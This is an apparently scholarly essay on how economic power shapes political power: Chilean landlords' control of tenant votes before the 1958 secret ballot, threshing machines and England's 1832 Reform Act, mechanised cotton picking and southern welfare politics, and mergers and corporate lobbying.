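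General conservatism in farming districts doesn't seem to explain the link between inquilinos and support for the right. Municipalities with more farm workers of other kinds did not favour the right in 1957, and in the main regression they leaned slightly against it. Large farms don't explain the link either, because the share of land in large farms stops mattering once the regression includes inquilinos. Both results fit the idea that landlords controlled the people who had a rent to lose. In the 2008 version of *Land and Power*, Baland and Robinson extend the data back to 1949 and find that the link was stable until the reform, which is evidence against a slow decline that had already begun.

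The size of the change is less certain. The average number of votes cast per municipality rose from 2,876 to 7,248 between 1957 and 1965, and no record shows how many of the new voters were inquilinos. If few of them were, the estimate exaggerates the effect of the ballot. When Baland and Robinson assume that the fraction of inquilinos who voted stayed constant and let each province follow its own trend, the estimated change shrinks to −0.156 and is no longer statistically significant. The evidence that landlords controlled votes before the reform is stronger, because the 1957 coefficient does not depend on who registered later.

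The rise of the Christian Democrats is a rival explanation for the right's losses. The party courted peasants with a programme of reform, won the presidency in 1964 and gained most in 1965 where inquilinos were numerous. In 1961, after the ballot reform but before that victory, the fall in the right's vote in the inquilino municipalities was smaller, and in some versions of the test absent. Baland and Robinson expected voters and parties to take time to adjust. Perhaps inquilinos could leave the right from 1958 but had little reason to until another party offered them something.

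### What the votes were worth

Land prices can respond to a reform well before the next election, which makes them a better test of timing. For *The Political Value of Land*, Baland and Robinson (2011) collected 1,117 advertisements for farms of more than 50 hectares, published in the newspaper *El Mercurio* from August 1956 to December 1960. The average asking price per hectare, adjusted for inflation, fell by 36% after the reform. It fell by about 39% in provinces where inquilinos made up an above-average share of farm workers, and by about 20% elsewhere.

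Baland and Robinson's regression controls for farm size, province and time trends. Each additional percentage point of inquilinos in a province's farm workforce was associated with a further fall of about 2% in land prices at the reform. Inquilinos were 12.4% of the workforce nationally, so they attribute a fall of 24.8% to the loss of political control. The estimate is in logarithms, and converting it exactly gives about 22%. The reform had no detectable effect on prices where there were no inquilinos. The abstract of their published article (2012), as quoted by Bellemare in *Land and Politics*, gives a fall of about 26% in areas where these ties predominated.

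Baland and Robinson check whether control of votes could plausibly account for a quarter of a farm's price. They start with a 1915 price of 40 to 100 pesos per vote, from a time when parties openly bought votes in Chilean cities. Adjusted for inflation and the larger electorate, that is between 3,336 and 8,340 pesos in 1957, or 95 to 238 days' work at the minimum farm wage. Since Chile held 13 elections every 24 years, permanent control of one vote would be worth roughly 60,000 to 150,000 pesos at an interest rate of 3%.

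On a large farm in the Central Valley, the inquilinos' own votes are worth 4% to 13% of the farm's value. Including their spouses' votes would double that, and including the votes of all the farm's workers would make it 10% to 41%. So 25% is possible, but only if landlords controlled more people than the inquilinos or received favours worth more than the old price of a vote in the cities.

Land prices might also have fallen because landowners feared that freed rural voters would elect a government that would redistribute land. Baland and Robinson reply that a conservative, Jorge Alessandri, won the presidency in 1958, that the stock market rose slightly afterwards, and that owners had little reason to fear expropriation based on an estate's size until a 1967 law. That seems a good answer to the fear of outright confiscation. But landowners could still have expected farm unions, higher wages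 and fewer roads, especially where inquilinos had been supplying the votes. Baland and Robinson reasonably count influence over such policies as part of the political rent, so the 25% is not purely the price of votes.

Inflation is harder to rule out. People had bought land to protect their savings, and some may have sold when prices became steadier under Alessandri. Baland and Robinson admit that they cannot entirely disprove this, but they point out that advertisements became less frequent after the reform, when a rush to sell should have produced more. The explanation also requires that savers had preferred provinces with many inquilinos, which is conceivable, since land there was already more expensive. The data are also rough, because they record asking prices and rely on an annual price index, in a country where inflation had reached 76% in 1955.

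### A tax on workers or a different ballot

A company that replaces its support staff may never think about the political effect, but Chilean landlords knew about theirs and received something for it, which is why it affected the price of land. It was still an externality for everyone outside the bargain. Landowners held more seats in the legislature than a free vote would have given them, and nobody compensated the townspeople and smallholders who lived under it. The land price measures only the landlords' gain, and other citizens' losses could have been larger or smaller.

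A Pigouvian charge would have been a poor remedy even if a regulator had known how large those losses were. If the government had taxed landlords p for every worker, they would have stopped hiring people for their votes, but they would have kept controlling the votes of everyone they still employed, because each vote was still worth p. Workers who lost their jobs would have lost their economic rent. The secret ballot instead reduced p to zero, because no party will pay a landlord for a vote he cannot show he delivered. It required no tax on employment and no estimate of the harm.

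The secret ballot may also have harmed some workers. In the model, landlords who can no longer sell their workers' votes want fewer employees. Inquilinos fell from 12.4% of the farm workforce in 1955 to 7.6% in 1965, which fits the prediction, although other changes in farming could also have caused the decline.

The reform also had to get through a political system that vote control had helped to shape. Baland and Robinson think it most likely passed because President Carlos Ibáñez, a former dictator who had returned to office in 1952 amid widespread disgust with the established parties, wanted to break their hold on power. If so, the correction came from a political rival who expected to benefit. The reform may also have unsettled the compromise between landowners and urban groups on which Chilean democracy had rested since 1932. It made Chile's landowners worse off, and they were a powerful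 group, like the city dwellers hurt by reform in Ghana, but far too much else happened before the coup of 1973 to blame the coup on the ballot.

### Dominant employers and secret votes

Before 1913, French ballots were secret in name only, because officials could often identify a vote by the thickness or colour of the paper and tell the voter's landlord or employer. Even a properly secret ballot hides only the choice of candidate. Baland and Robinson note that an employer can still punish anything visible, such as joining a union, demonstrating or campaigning. Campaigning can also help people get jobs. Uberti, Imami and Mendola found in *Votes for Work?* that supporters of Albania's ruling party gained employment and earnings before an election, especially those who found it easiest to campaign.

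An employer may also influence a vote without seeing it. *Firms as Electoral Monopsonies* (Avenancio-León, Barbalau and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility in the United States. A monopsony is a market with one dominant buyer, here a company that dominates the local demand for labour. In the paper's survey, workers at major local employers were more likely to receive political messages from their employer and to report that it influenced how they voted and what they expected from their careers.

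In their model, the employer influences what people believe an election will do to wages and jobs. In a simple example that is not theirs, a policy would save a worker $500, but she would be $10,000 worse off if it led to her losing her job. If she thinks there is a 2% chance of that, the expected loss is $200 and she supports the policy. If her employer persuades her that the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $1,000 and she votes against it. The employer's dominance matters because the warning would not sway her if she could get an equally good job nearby.

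Avenancio-León and colleagues distinguish two channels. In the passive channel, workers consider the company's interests without prompting because their pay depends on them. In the active channel, the company deliberately shapes their expectations, and voters may then oppose policies they would otherwise support. The passive channel is closer to the usual idea of an externality, because a company that buys its local rivals increases the number of voters with a stake in its success even if its managers never think about elections. It is less obviously harmful, though, since a miner who votes to protect a mine may understand her own interests well.

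Some companies actively try to influence their workers' politics. The Intercept (2018) reported that an umbrella group of American mining companies had pushed workers to support candidates, mostly Republicans, whom company lobbyists had endorsed. Hertel-Fernandez's *Turning Americans into Employee Voters* describes a national survey from April 2015 in which 13% of workers said their employer had contacted them about particular issues or candidates. Another 11% had received messages only about registration and turnout.

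To measure the effect on elections, Avenancio-León and colleagues combine individual voting records with a shift-share design. It predicts changes in local employers' power from how concentrated each industry became nationally and how many local people already worked in it. If meat-packing consolidated across the country, for example, a county that already had many meat-packing jobs would count as more exposed than one with few. This reduces the risk that the results reflect local politics attracting large employers. They find that greater electoral monopsony power raises turnout among Republicans.

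They also estimate that reducing this power could have narrowly changed the outcomes of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections. Both were close in the states that decided them, so a small effect on turnout could have been enough. This estimate is more speculative than the turnout result, because companies and parties would have adapted. In the model, influence over workers substitutes for campaign spending, so companies with less influence might have donated more.

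The turnout result has other possible explanations. An industry may consolidate because it is in decline, and the decline might lead more Republicans to vote whatever their employers tell them. *Organizational Civic Culture*, by Hurst, Kaga and colleagues, also finds that people vote more when their co-workers do, especially when more of those co-workers share their party. A large employer with a mostly Republican workforce could therefore raise Republican turnout without sending any messages. In *Your boss may run the most effective get-out-the-vote drive in America*, Goodman (2026) and another chief executive describe a study of 8 million people who changed jobs. Those who moved from an employer at the 25th percentile for turnout to one at the 75th became 5.8 percentage points more likely to vote, and the effect held across political affiliations. The survey makes some employer influence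 likely, but higher Republican turnout alone doesn't show whether the cause is deliberate persuasion, shared interests or workplace habits.

Dominant employers have not always brought out votes for the right. Scheve, Serlin and White (2026), in *Market Power and Distorted Democracy in the Progressive Era*, find that growing concentration in the American steel industry from 1880 to 1916 lowered turnout and increased support for left-wing parties. Yet legislators' positions on labour and antitrust policy moved away from those of their voters. In their model, concentration leads firms to repress workers more, which can lose them the workers' votes, but it also gives firms more influence over policy.

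A secret ballot would do little in either American case. It worked in Chile because the landlord needed proof of how his workers had voted. A steel company with influence over legislators doesn't need that proof, and neither does an employer who can change what workers expect from an election. *Firms as Electoral Monopsonies* considers a counterfactual in which the employer is less dominant. Achieving that in practice would require intervening in the labour market, which Chile did not need to do.

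## Farm machines and political power in England and the American South

The secret ballot changed what a Chilean landlord could gain from controlling his workers. A machine can also change this by reducing the number of workers he needs. English farmers bought threshing machines in growing numbers after 1810, and planters in the American South bought mechanical cotton pickers after the Second World War. Farm workers in both places lost bargaining power because their employers could now do without many of them. Yet Parliament widened the right to vote in 1832 and Congress expanded federal welfare in the 1960s, and some economists think the machines helped bring about these reforms.

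### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

English farm labourers spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain loose with a wooden flail. This could provide half of a labourer's winter income. Caprettini and Voth (2020) report in *Rage against the Machines* that a horse-driven machine let one worker thresh about five times as much. In 1834 winter unemployment was 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% where they had not.

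In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and the unrest spread across much of southern and eastern England. Crowds burned haystacks and extorted money from farmers and parsons, who also received threatening letters signed by a fictional Captain Swing. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines by the end of the year. The army eventually restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

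To find out whether the machines caused the riots, Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, and added the machines listed in official farm surveys. Among the 9,674 parishes they compared, the chance of a riot was 13.6% in those with no recorded machine and 26.1% in those with at least one. After they controlled for population, occupations and distance from the first riots, each extra machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

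Farmers who expected trouble might not have bought threshing machines, which would hide part of the machines' effect on unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore use soil type to predict how many machines a parish had. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and wheat was hard to grow in Britain's heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to their labourers' mood. Before 1830, these parishes had about as much unrest as others. Using only the differences in machine numbers that soil predicts, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots.

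The estimated effect of 6.5 riots per recorded machine is huge, probably in large part because the records are patchy. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of them. If the records include about one machine in nine, the effect would be roughly 0.7 riots per actual machine. There is good evidence that threshing machines caused riots, but it doesn't show how many. Multiplying the simple comparison's estimate by the number of recorded machines gives about 7% of the riots, while doing the same with the soil-based estimate gives more riots than actually took place.

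Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots were like a wildfire. Someone will always throw a match, he argued, so the question is why the forest was dry. The harvest had been poor, and news of a revolution in France had reached England. The machines also seem to have mattered more where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. The machines' effect was only a third as large near industrial towns, where people could find other work.

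### A promise that nobody believes

The labourers could frighten landowners for only a few months. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, base a theory of democracy on the idea that the poor can threaten the rich only temporarily. In their model, a rich elite starts with all the political power. The poor majority can take over the economy by revolting, but a revolt destroys part of it.

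The poor gain from a revolt when the rich's share of income exceeds the share that the revolt would destroy. Suppose total income is 100, of which the rich receive 60 and the poor 40, and a revolt would destroy 40. The poor would then have the remaining 60, a gain of 20. If the rich received only 35, a revolt would reduce the poor's income from 65 to 60. Under this condition, any technology that shifts income from workers to owners, including AI, makes revolt more attractive unless it also increases the share of income that a revolt would destroy.

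The rich could try to prevent a revolt by giving money to the poor. But the poor can organise a revolt only in some years, and once the danger has passed the rich have no reason to continue the transfers. The same kind of commitment problem undermines an owner's promise to compensate workers later. Suppose the poor can threaten revolt one year in ten, and the rich can transfer at most 25 in any year because heavier taxes would drive production out of the taxed market. If the poor settle for transfers, they get 65 this year but an average of only 42.5 in later years. A revolt would give them 60 every year, so they revolt.

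Giving the poor majority the vote solves this problem, because they will then tax the rich every year and can count on their 65. The rich keep 35, which is better than losing everything.

If the poor could threaten revolt every year, the rich would have to pay them every year, so the poor could rely on the money without having the vote. The rich would pay only enough to prevent a revolt, which in the example is 20 a year. That gives the poor 60 and leaves the rich with 40, more than the 35 they would keep in a democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore conclude that elites are less likely to extend the vote when the poor are well organised. They use this to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state while Britain and France got a wider franchise. In a later paper, *A Theory of Political Transitions*, they add that the threat is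 greatest in periods such as recessions, when the poor have least to lose from revolting.

Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, described his motives in similar terms. He opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably helped spread the vote in Europe, but they think the threat of revolution was the main reason the vote reached poorer people in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

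### The election of 1831

Grey's reform bill passed a vote in the House of Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301. He then called an election, which was in effect a referendum on reform. At most 3% of the English population could vote, and many voters lived in small market towns surrounded by the farmland where labourers had been rioting. Grey's party, the Whigs, and a few Radicals supported the bill, while most Tories opposed it. The reformers' average share of the seats in English constituencies rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in the new election.

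Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, count the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each extra riot was associated with a gain of 0.47 percentage points for the reformers, after adjusting for earlier support for the Whigs. The reformers did about 5.2 points better in the quarter of constituencies with the most riots nearby than in the quarter with the fewest. Aidt and Franck say this accounts for about half of the reformers' 13.7-point gain, but 5.2 points is closer to two fifths of it.

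Their other methods give larger effects. When they match constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none, the difference is about 14 points. The riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, the village in Kent where they began, so they also estimate the effect using only the differences in rioting predicted by travel time from there. By this method, each riot adds 2.53 points. The riots do not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them, so the affected places were probably not already turning towards reform. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away had no detectable effect, which suggests that voters reacted to what they had seen themselves.

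Aidt and Franck conclude that without the riots the Whigs would not have won a majority, and the bill would almost surely have stalled. Saiegh (2024) disputes this in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*. Saiegh thinks the larger estimates are misleading because the effect of a riot varied from place to place and did not rise steadily with the number of riots. In the paper's online appendix, Saiegh calculates that the riots won the reformers between 23 and 30 seats, or 46 on a broader measure. Each seat that changes sides moves the government's margin by two votes, so losing 46 would have cut it by 92, slightly less than the average margin of 96.5 in votes on reform. The government would have survived an average vote, though only just if it had lost all 46 seats, and it might have lost some of the closer votes.

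Saiegh's results by farming region are a bigger problem for the idea that threshing machines led to reform. The machines and the riots were concentrated in the cereal-growing region, but Saiegh finds no detectable effect of riots on the vote there after adjusting for other differences between constituencies. The effect is clear in the dairy region. The cereal estimate is imprecise and does not rule out an effect as small as 0.47 points per riot. Even so, riots are least clearly linked to votes in the region where machines are most likely to have caused the riots.

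There is also some doubt about how the riots spread. Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, find that news of them travelled through personal and trade networks rather than transport networks, and that local organisers played an important part. Aidt and Franck's use of road distance depends on labourers having copied riots they heard about along the roads. They also assume that reformers were not organising the unrest. The local organisers were not necessarily parliamentary reformers, however.

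Even if the riots won the election for the Whigs, the outcome differs from that in Acemoglu and Robinson's model because the labourers did not get the vote. The Reform Act gave it to better-off householders in the towns and larger tenants in the counties, and the electorate grew from 2–3% of the population to 4–6%. In the basic model, extending the vote does not work as a commitment if the poor can still be outvoted. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters feared an alliance between the rioters and middle-class radicals, and hoped to prevent it by giving part of the middle class the vote. In 1834 the reformed Parliament passed a new poor law that made relief harsher for labourers.

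Evidence from other countries is mixed. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* describes research linking a revolution somewhere in Europe to a 75% increase in the odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries. But Haggard and Kaufman find in *Inequality and Regime Change* that conflict between elites and masses over income drove less than a third of the reversals of democracy they studied, and they propose other explanations for why countries move to or from democracy.

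### Cotton pickers and the planters' politics

Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue in *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (1999) that machines changed what employers in the American South wanted from government.

Planters needed many workers to pick cotton and could lose part of the crop if workers left before the harvest. Southern states denied most black people the vote, and the courts gave them little protection. Planters offered loyal workers credit, housing, help with medical bills and protection from the sheriff or a mob. Alston and Ferrie call this paternalism. It kept workers on the plantation because they could not get these things elsewhere, much as an inquilino in Chile stayed loyal because he could not find as good a position. A federal pension or relief payment would have made the planter's protection less valuable, so he would have had to offer higher wages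 instead.

Planters had the political means to prevent this. Few southerners could vote and the Democrats faced little competition, so southern members of Congress often kept their seats for decades. Congress awarded committee chairs by seniority, which gave these members great influence over legislation. The Social Security Act of 1935 excluded farm and domestic workers from old-age and unemployment insurance and left the states much of the control over aid to the elderly poor.

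In 1950 machines picked less than a tenth of the American cotton crop, but by the late 1960s they picked nearly all of it. A planter with a mechanical picker no longer had an economic reason to keep workers dependent on him, and might have preferred them to leave. Alston and Ferrie argue that southern politicians then stopped blocking federal welfare. In 1964 Congress passed a permanent food stamp programme and President Lyndon Johnson's main anti-poverty bill. Phil Landrum, a conservative Georgia Democrat, sponsored the anti-poverty bill in the House.

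Their evidence comes from the terms on which planters employed people, the positions southern politicians took and the order of events. These are consistent with one another, but they do not test the argument as the comparison of English parishes does, and each has another possible explanation.

The historian Larry DeWitt argues that Congress excluded farm workers in 1935 mainly for administrative reasons. The Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, had warned that the new payroll tax would be hard to collect from them, and most of the workers left out were white. The timing of later changes also fits poorly with the view that planters opposed coverage while they relied on hand labor. Congress extended old-age insurance to regularly employed farm workers in 1950 and to many more in 1954, when people still picked most cotton by hand. The 1950 change did little for seasonal pickers, so it may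 not have worried planters much, but the 1954 change is harder to explain.

The southern votes of the 1960s may have had little to do with farm machines. Rural Democrats supported food stamps in 1964 partly in exchange for urban members' votes for cotton and wheat subsidies. The Democrats won a landslide later that year, so northern liberals needed fewer southern votes to pass programmes such as Medicare and Medicaid.

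Planters may also have mechanised because their workers were already leaving. The economists Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev estimated in 1986 that higher wages in other jobs caused about four fifths of the decline in hand-picking, and cheaper machines caused the rest. After the Mississippi flood of 1927, many black residents left the flooded counties and did not return. Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu (2014) found that landowners in those counties later mechanised more than landowners in similar counties that had not flooded.

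Alston and Ferrie could be right about the planters' motives even if planters bought machines because the pickers had already left. A planter who no longer needs pickers has no reason to oppose their pensions, whether they left or he replaced them. But if the pickers left first, the political change began with their decision to leave.

The argument also explains welfare policy much better than civil rights. Machines were already picking most of the cotton by 1964, yet nearly every southern senator voted against the Civil Rights Act that year. Planters may have become indifferent to federal pensions, but most southern politicians were still determined to preserve white rule. Black southerners won legal equality and the vote through their own organising, court cases and the support of politicians from other regions.

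### When losing bargaining power did not mean losing rights

The two cases suggest different reasons why rights can expand after workers lose bargaining power. In England, the machines gave labourers a reason to riot, which may have made them more powerful for one winter than they had been at work. They lost their income suddenly and in the same places, often with no other job nearby, and their employers' property was easy to burn. In the South, on Alston and Ferrie's account, rights could expand because employers had less to gain from keeping workers dependent, not because the workers had become more threatening.

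In both countries, some powerful people already wanted reform. Grey and the other Whig leaders had favoured a limited extension of the vote long before the riots. Aidt and Franck think that reform would have come without the unrest, though not in 1832. In the United States, politicians from outside the South wanted to expand federal welfare, and many black southerners could vote for them after moving north. If planters had governed alone, their indifference would not have led to pensions, and they might just have stopped protecting workers they no longer needed.

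The riots may have given the English labourers some direct influence over their employers' later choices, even though they still had none over Parliament. A 2017 version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas where labourers had rioted.

The machines probably contributed to both reforms. The case is stronger for England, where there is good evidence that they caused riots, though the effect on the Reform Act is uncertain even there. A regulator in the 1820s could have charged farmers for the risk to their neighbours' haystacks, but charging them for the political effects too would have required knowing whether riots would lead to reform or only to repression. That depended partly on who was in office. The Tories lost power to the Whigs in November 1830, at the height of the riots. If they had stayed in office,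 the same unrest might have delayed reform.

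## Zingales on large firms, mergers and lobbying

An English farmer who bought a threshing machine had almost no political influence of his own, but a large company can have a great deal. In 1600 the crown gave the East India Company a 15-year trading monopoly. When Parliament later chartered a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the competitor's stock to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million and got its monopoly back. It kept at least part of that monopoly until 1833 through more lobbying and some bribes.

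In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, Zingales uses this history as a warning about market power, a firm's ability to hold its price above cost without losing its customers. A firm with market power can influence politics more easily than its smaller competitors, and it has more to lose if politicians turn against it. It therefore uses money to gain political power, which it then uses to make more money. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that ruled Florence.

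### From contracts to lobbying

In the simplest economic theory, a firm has no power over anyone, because customers and workers who dislike its terms can go elsewhere. Zingales starts from a case where they can't. A factory wants a customised machine, and many manufacturers compete for the order. Once one of them has begun the work, the machine is worth more to this buyer than to anyone else, and no other manufacturer could finish it as cheaply. Both sides now gain by completing the deal with each other, and they have to divide that gain. Their contract won't settle every dispute about it, because nobody could foresee everything that might happen. The division then depends on things like who owns the half-built machine, how long each side can wait and how quickly the courts work.

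Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves some questions open. Zingales extends the idea to laws and regulations. If the rules don't fully determine who gets a rent, firms have a reason to press regulators, judges and politicians for a larger share of it. Firms in a highly competitive market have few rents to fight over. A firm with market power has more, and it also has more reason to fear that the government will take them. For example, if everyone uses a trading exchange because everyone else does, a government could take most of the exchange's profits without reducing trade very much, so its owners have good reason to want political allies.

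Zingales thinks that where outright bribery is illegal, a firm's influence depends on four economic traits. The first is its ability to make credible long-term promises, such as a future job for a helpful official. During the 2008 financial crisis, an offer from Citigroup was not very credible because the bank might have failed, but JPMorgan Chase looked likely to survive. The second trait is the firm's power in the job market for a particular skill. A nuclear engineer at a regulatory agency may have few other possible employers, and would be unwise to offend one of them. The third trait is the firm's ability to present its own interest as a noble cause, as the mortgage company Fannie Mae did with home ownership. The fourth trait is control over its public image, which can come from employing many people, advertising, owning media or data, or paying for research.

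According to Zingales, size and market concentration strengthen all four, but a firm can be influential without dominating the market for its product. The main employer in a town can be very influential there even if it sells everything in a competitive market elsewhere.

Zingales wants a "goldilocks" balance of power between the state and firms, not the removal of business from politics. A state that is too weak cannot enforce property rights, and one that is too strong may seize property. Firms that are too strong can shape property rights to suit themselves. He thinks the Scandinavian countries today and the United States in the second half of the twentieth century have come closest to this balance. Russia has been off balance in both directions, with rich businessmen controlling the government under Boris Yeltsin and the government controlling them under Putin. Zingales gives no way to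 measure the balance, so it can't settle disagreements about whether a company has too much influence.

### Why rivals might lobby more after merging

A merger is a private decision, which the owners of two firms usually make because they expect lower costs or higher profits. Any influence over the law that the merged firm gains is a political externality.

Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, explain why a merger might increase political influence even if the merged firm is no bigger than the two original firms combined. In their model, two firms can lobby for protection, such as a tariff on foreign goods. When a tariff lets them charge more, each expands to win sales from the other, which brings the price back down and passes part of the gain to customers. A merged firm keeps more of the gain, so protection is worth more to it.

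Here is an example with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Each unit costs 1 to make. Customers would pay 11 for the first unit, and the price falls by 1 for each further unit sold. Protection raises the price that customers will pay by R. The policymaker dislikes protection and will grant it only if lobbying makes up for a loss of R²/2. The joint profit, before the cost of lobbying, is

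2(10 + R)²/9 for two rivals, and (10 + R)²/4 for a merged firm.

Protection increases until one more unit of it adds as much to profit as it costs the policymaker.

| | Two rivals | Merged firm |
|---|---|---|
| Joint profit without protection | 22.2 | 25 |
| Protection, R | 8 | 10 |
| Joint profit with protection | 72 | 100 |
| Spending on lobbying | 32 | 50 |
| Profit after lobbying | 40 | 50 |

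Merging raises profit by 10 with lobbying but would raise it by only 2.8 if nobody could lobby, so most of the reason to merge is political. The political share of the gain would be smaller if the policymaker disliked protection more. The price one company pays for another may include the value of extra influence, just as the price of a Chilean estate included the value of its workers' votes.

In a sense, the merger corrects an externality. Each firm had ignored the harm its extra output did to the other's profit, and a single owner now takes that harm into account. Coase expected people to reach arrangements like this when they could bargain easily, but the customers were not part of this bargain. Cowgill and colleagues describe consumers as harmed twice, through prices and through regulation. The firm compensates the policymaker for the worse policy by lobbying, but does not compensate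 the public.

Firms also lobby against each other, for example when they are on opposite sides of an antitrust case. In the 2021 version of *Political Power and Market Power*, a merger reduces this kind of lobbying because the two firms no longer have conflicting interests. In theory, mergers could therefore either increase or reduce lobbying overall.

### Lobbying after American mergers

Cowgill and colleagues studied American companies from 1999 to 2017. They treated companies that had merged with one another by 2017 as a single unit from the start. If one company spent $300,000 on lobbying before a merger and its partner spent $100,000, they compared the merged company's spending with $400,000. Grouping companies this way produced about 12,000 units, most of which were single companies that never merged with another in the sample. Only 16% of the units lobbied the federal government during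 the period.

Cowgill and colleagues first compare each unit's lobbying spending before and after a merger, using companies that were not merging at the time to estimate what would have happened without it. They adjust for changes in revenue and, in the fuller version, for industry trends and the election cycle. After the average merger, lobbying rose by $69,000 to $74,000 per half-year. Something else, such as new competition from abroad, might have caused both the merger and the lobbying, but the results were similar when they adjusted for anything that affected a whole industry in a given half-year.

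The second design relies on mergers coming in waves. It is a shift-share design, like the one in the study of dominant employers and voter turnout. It predicts how many mergers a unit will go through from how common mergers became in each industry and how much of the unit's initial revenue came from that industry. By this method, a merger raised lobbying by $142,000 to $179,000 per half-year. The estimate is more convincing in one respect, because a wave has little to do with any one company's plans. However, a wave can begin because the government has changed an industry's rules, which would give companies a reason to lobby whether or not they merged.

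Across both designs, the increase in lobbying was about 15% to 35% of what merging firms typically spent. It was larger for big companies and for mergers within one industry, as the model predicts. Trade associations also spent more when companies in their industry merged. The effect on campaign contributions is much less certain. Estimates range from about $4,000 to $11,000 per half-year, and some are not statistically significant.

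Mergers also led some companies to start lobbying. The chance that a company had set up its own lobbying team rose by 1.5 percentage points in the first design and about 7 points in the second. After setting up a team, companies lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years, so a single merger can have a lasting effect.

Cowgill and colleagues found little sign that lobbying rose in the six months before a merger, as it should have if the companies were just trying to get their mergers approved. They also found no evidence that merged companies discussed political risks with investors more often, which they might have done if they were defending themselves against new critics.

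McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, reached a more sceptical conclusion from lobbying records for the same years. They found no tendency for a few firms to dominate lobbying in industries where a few firms dominate sales. If anything, the relationship was negative. On average, only 39 of the 100 largest firms by revenue were among the 100 that spent most on lobbying. Firms also spent a smaller share of their revenue on lobbying as they grew.

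Both studies could be right. A merger could lead the merged firm, its competitors and their trade association all to spend more on lobbying, which would increase lobbying without making it more concentrated. Buying a competitor also differs from growing by attracting customers, because it removes a firm that would have competed away the gains from lobbying. McCarty and Shahshahani's results are therefore stronger evidence against the fear that the largest firms are crowding everyone else out of lobbying in Washington than against the narrower claim that mergers increase lobbying.

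Neither study shows what the extra lobbying achieved. McCarty and Shahshahani accept the finding of a large body of research that lobbying brings policy benefits to those who pay for it. But Cowgill and colleagues do not establish which policies the merged firms wanted, and they point out that consumers may benefit from some rules that an industry supports, such as safety standards.

Some evidence supports the other half of the circle, in which political influence adds to market power. Ferracuti, Michaely and Wellman (2025), in *Political Activism and Market Power*, find that politically active firms gained market power when government policy was especially uncertain, and that the gains lasted. They suggest that these firms were better informed about what the government would do and could invest while others waited. If that is right, a firm can benefit from its political connections even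 without changing any law.

### Why companies spend so little on politics

A few hundred thousand dollars a year is trivial for most large companies. Zingales reports that Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or one dollar for every $5,000 of its $80 billion in revenue. If political influence were as valuable as he thinks, one would expect companies to spend far more.

Zingales offers two explanations. The public is so badly organised that companies can often get their way cheaply. Companies may also have influence they don't pay for. An official who knows that an industry could refuse to hire her later may avoid offending it, even if nobody threatens her. He compares this influence to the power of a Mafia boss, which nobody would measure by the bribes he pays. Other companies have influence because their customers would object to regulation, as Uber's did.

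These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test, because both heavy and light spending would count as signs of power. Zingales agrees that the better evidence is what companies get from government. For example, Citicorp merged with the insurer Travelers in 1998, when the law still prohibited such a combination, and Congress changed the law the next year. He also cites Thomas Lambert's finding that regulators were 44.7% less likely to take enforcement action against banks that lobbied.

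Such evidence is suggestive, but banks that lobby may differ from other banks in ways that matter to regulators. Google employees and associates visited the White House 427 times between January 2009 and October 2015, and Zingales also wonders whether these visits helped to end a federal antitrust case that the agency's staff had supported. But the commissioners voted unanimously to drop the case, and they may simply have disagreed with their staff.

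### Market power and democracy in 80 countries

The economist Seda Basihos looked for the effect at the country level. She used the accounts of more than 57,000 listed companies to estimate how far prices exceeded production costs in 80 countries from 1990 to 2019, and compared the estimates with ratings of each country's democracy. Market power began to rise in the late 1980s, and democracy began to decline in the early 2000s. That order is consistent with her argument, but many other changes in between could also explain the decline.

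To isolate the effect of market power, Basihos uses unexpected events at individual companies, such as a supply problem or a successful new product. Some companies are so large that an event at one of them can change the national figure for market power, even if it has nothing to do with politics. She finds that democracy ratings fell after such events raised market power. From this she estimates that rising market power accounts for about a quarter of the recent global decline in democracy and nearly 42% of the American decline since 1995.

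The largest 5% of companies accounted for almost all of the effect. Where market power rose, elections became less clean, corruption increased and the media became more biased. The effect does not seem to have worked through income inequality. This fits what happened with bank branching in the United States, where household incomes became more equal while the largest banks may have gained influence.

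The strength of this evidence depends on whether the company events were unrelated to politics. In a country where the president's friends own the largest companies, a sudden improvement in a company's fortunes may be a political favour, and democracy may be declining there for the same reason. The 42% figure also depends on the average relationship across 80 countries holding in the United States. I trust the direction of the result more than its size. *Enemy of the democratic state* (Katic and Mizruchi, 2025) also finds that concentrated economic power is bad for democracy, and that companies' political connections and corruption may make the effect worse.

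### What a politician gains from a dominant firm

In most of these accounts, companies seek influence and politicians respond. *Market Competition and Political Influence* (Callander, Foarta and Sugaya, 2022) models a policymaker who also has something to gain and can favour one firm over its competitors. Competition Policy International's *The Understated Relationship Between Market Dominance and Political Influence* gives the example of baby formula in the United States, where exclusive government contracts gave a single producer a near-monopoly in each state.

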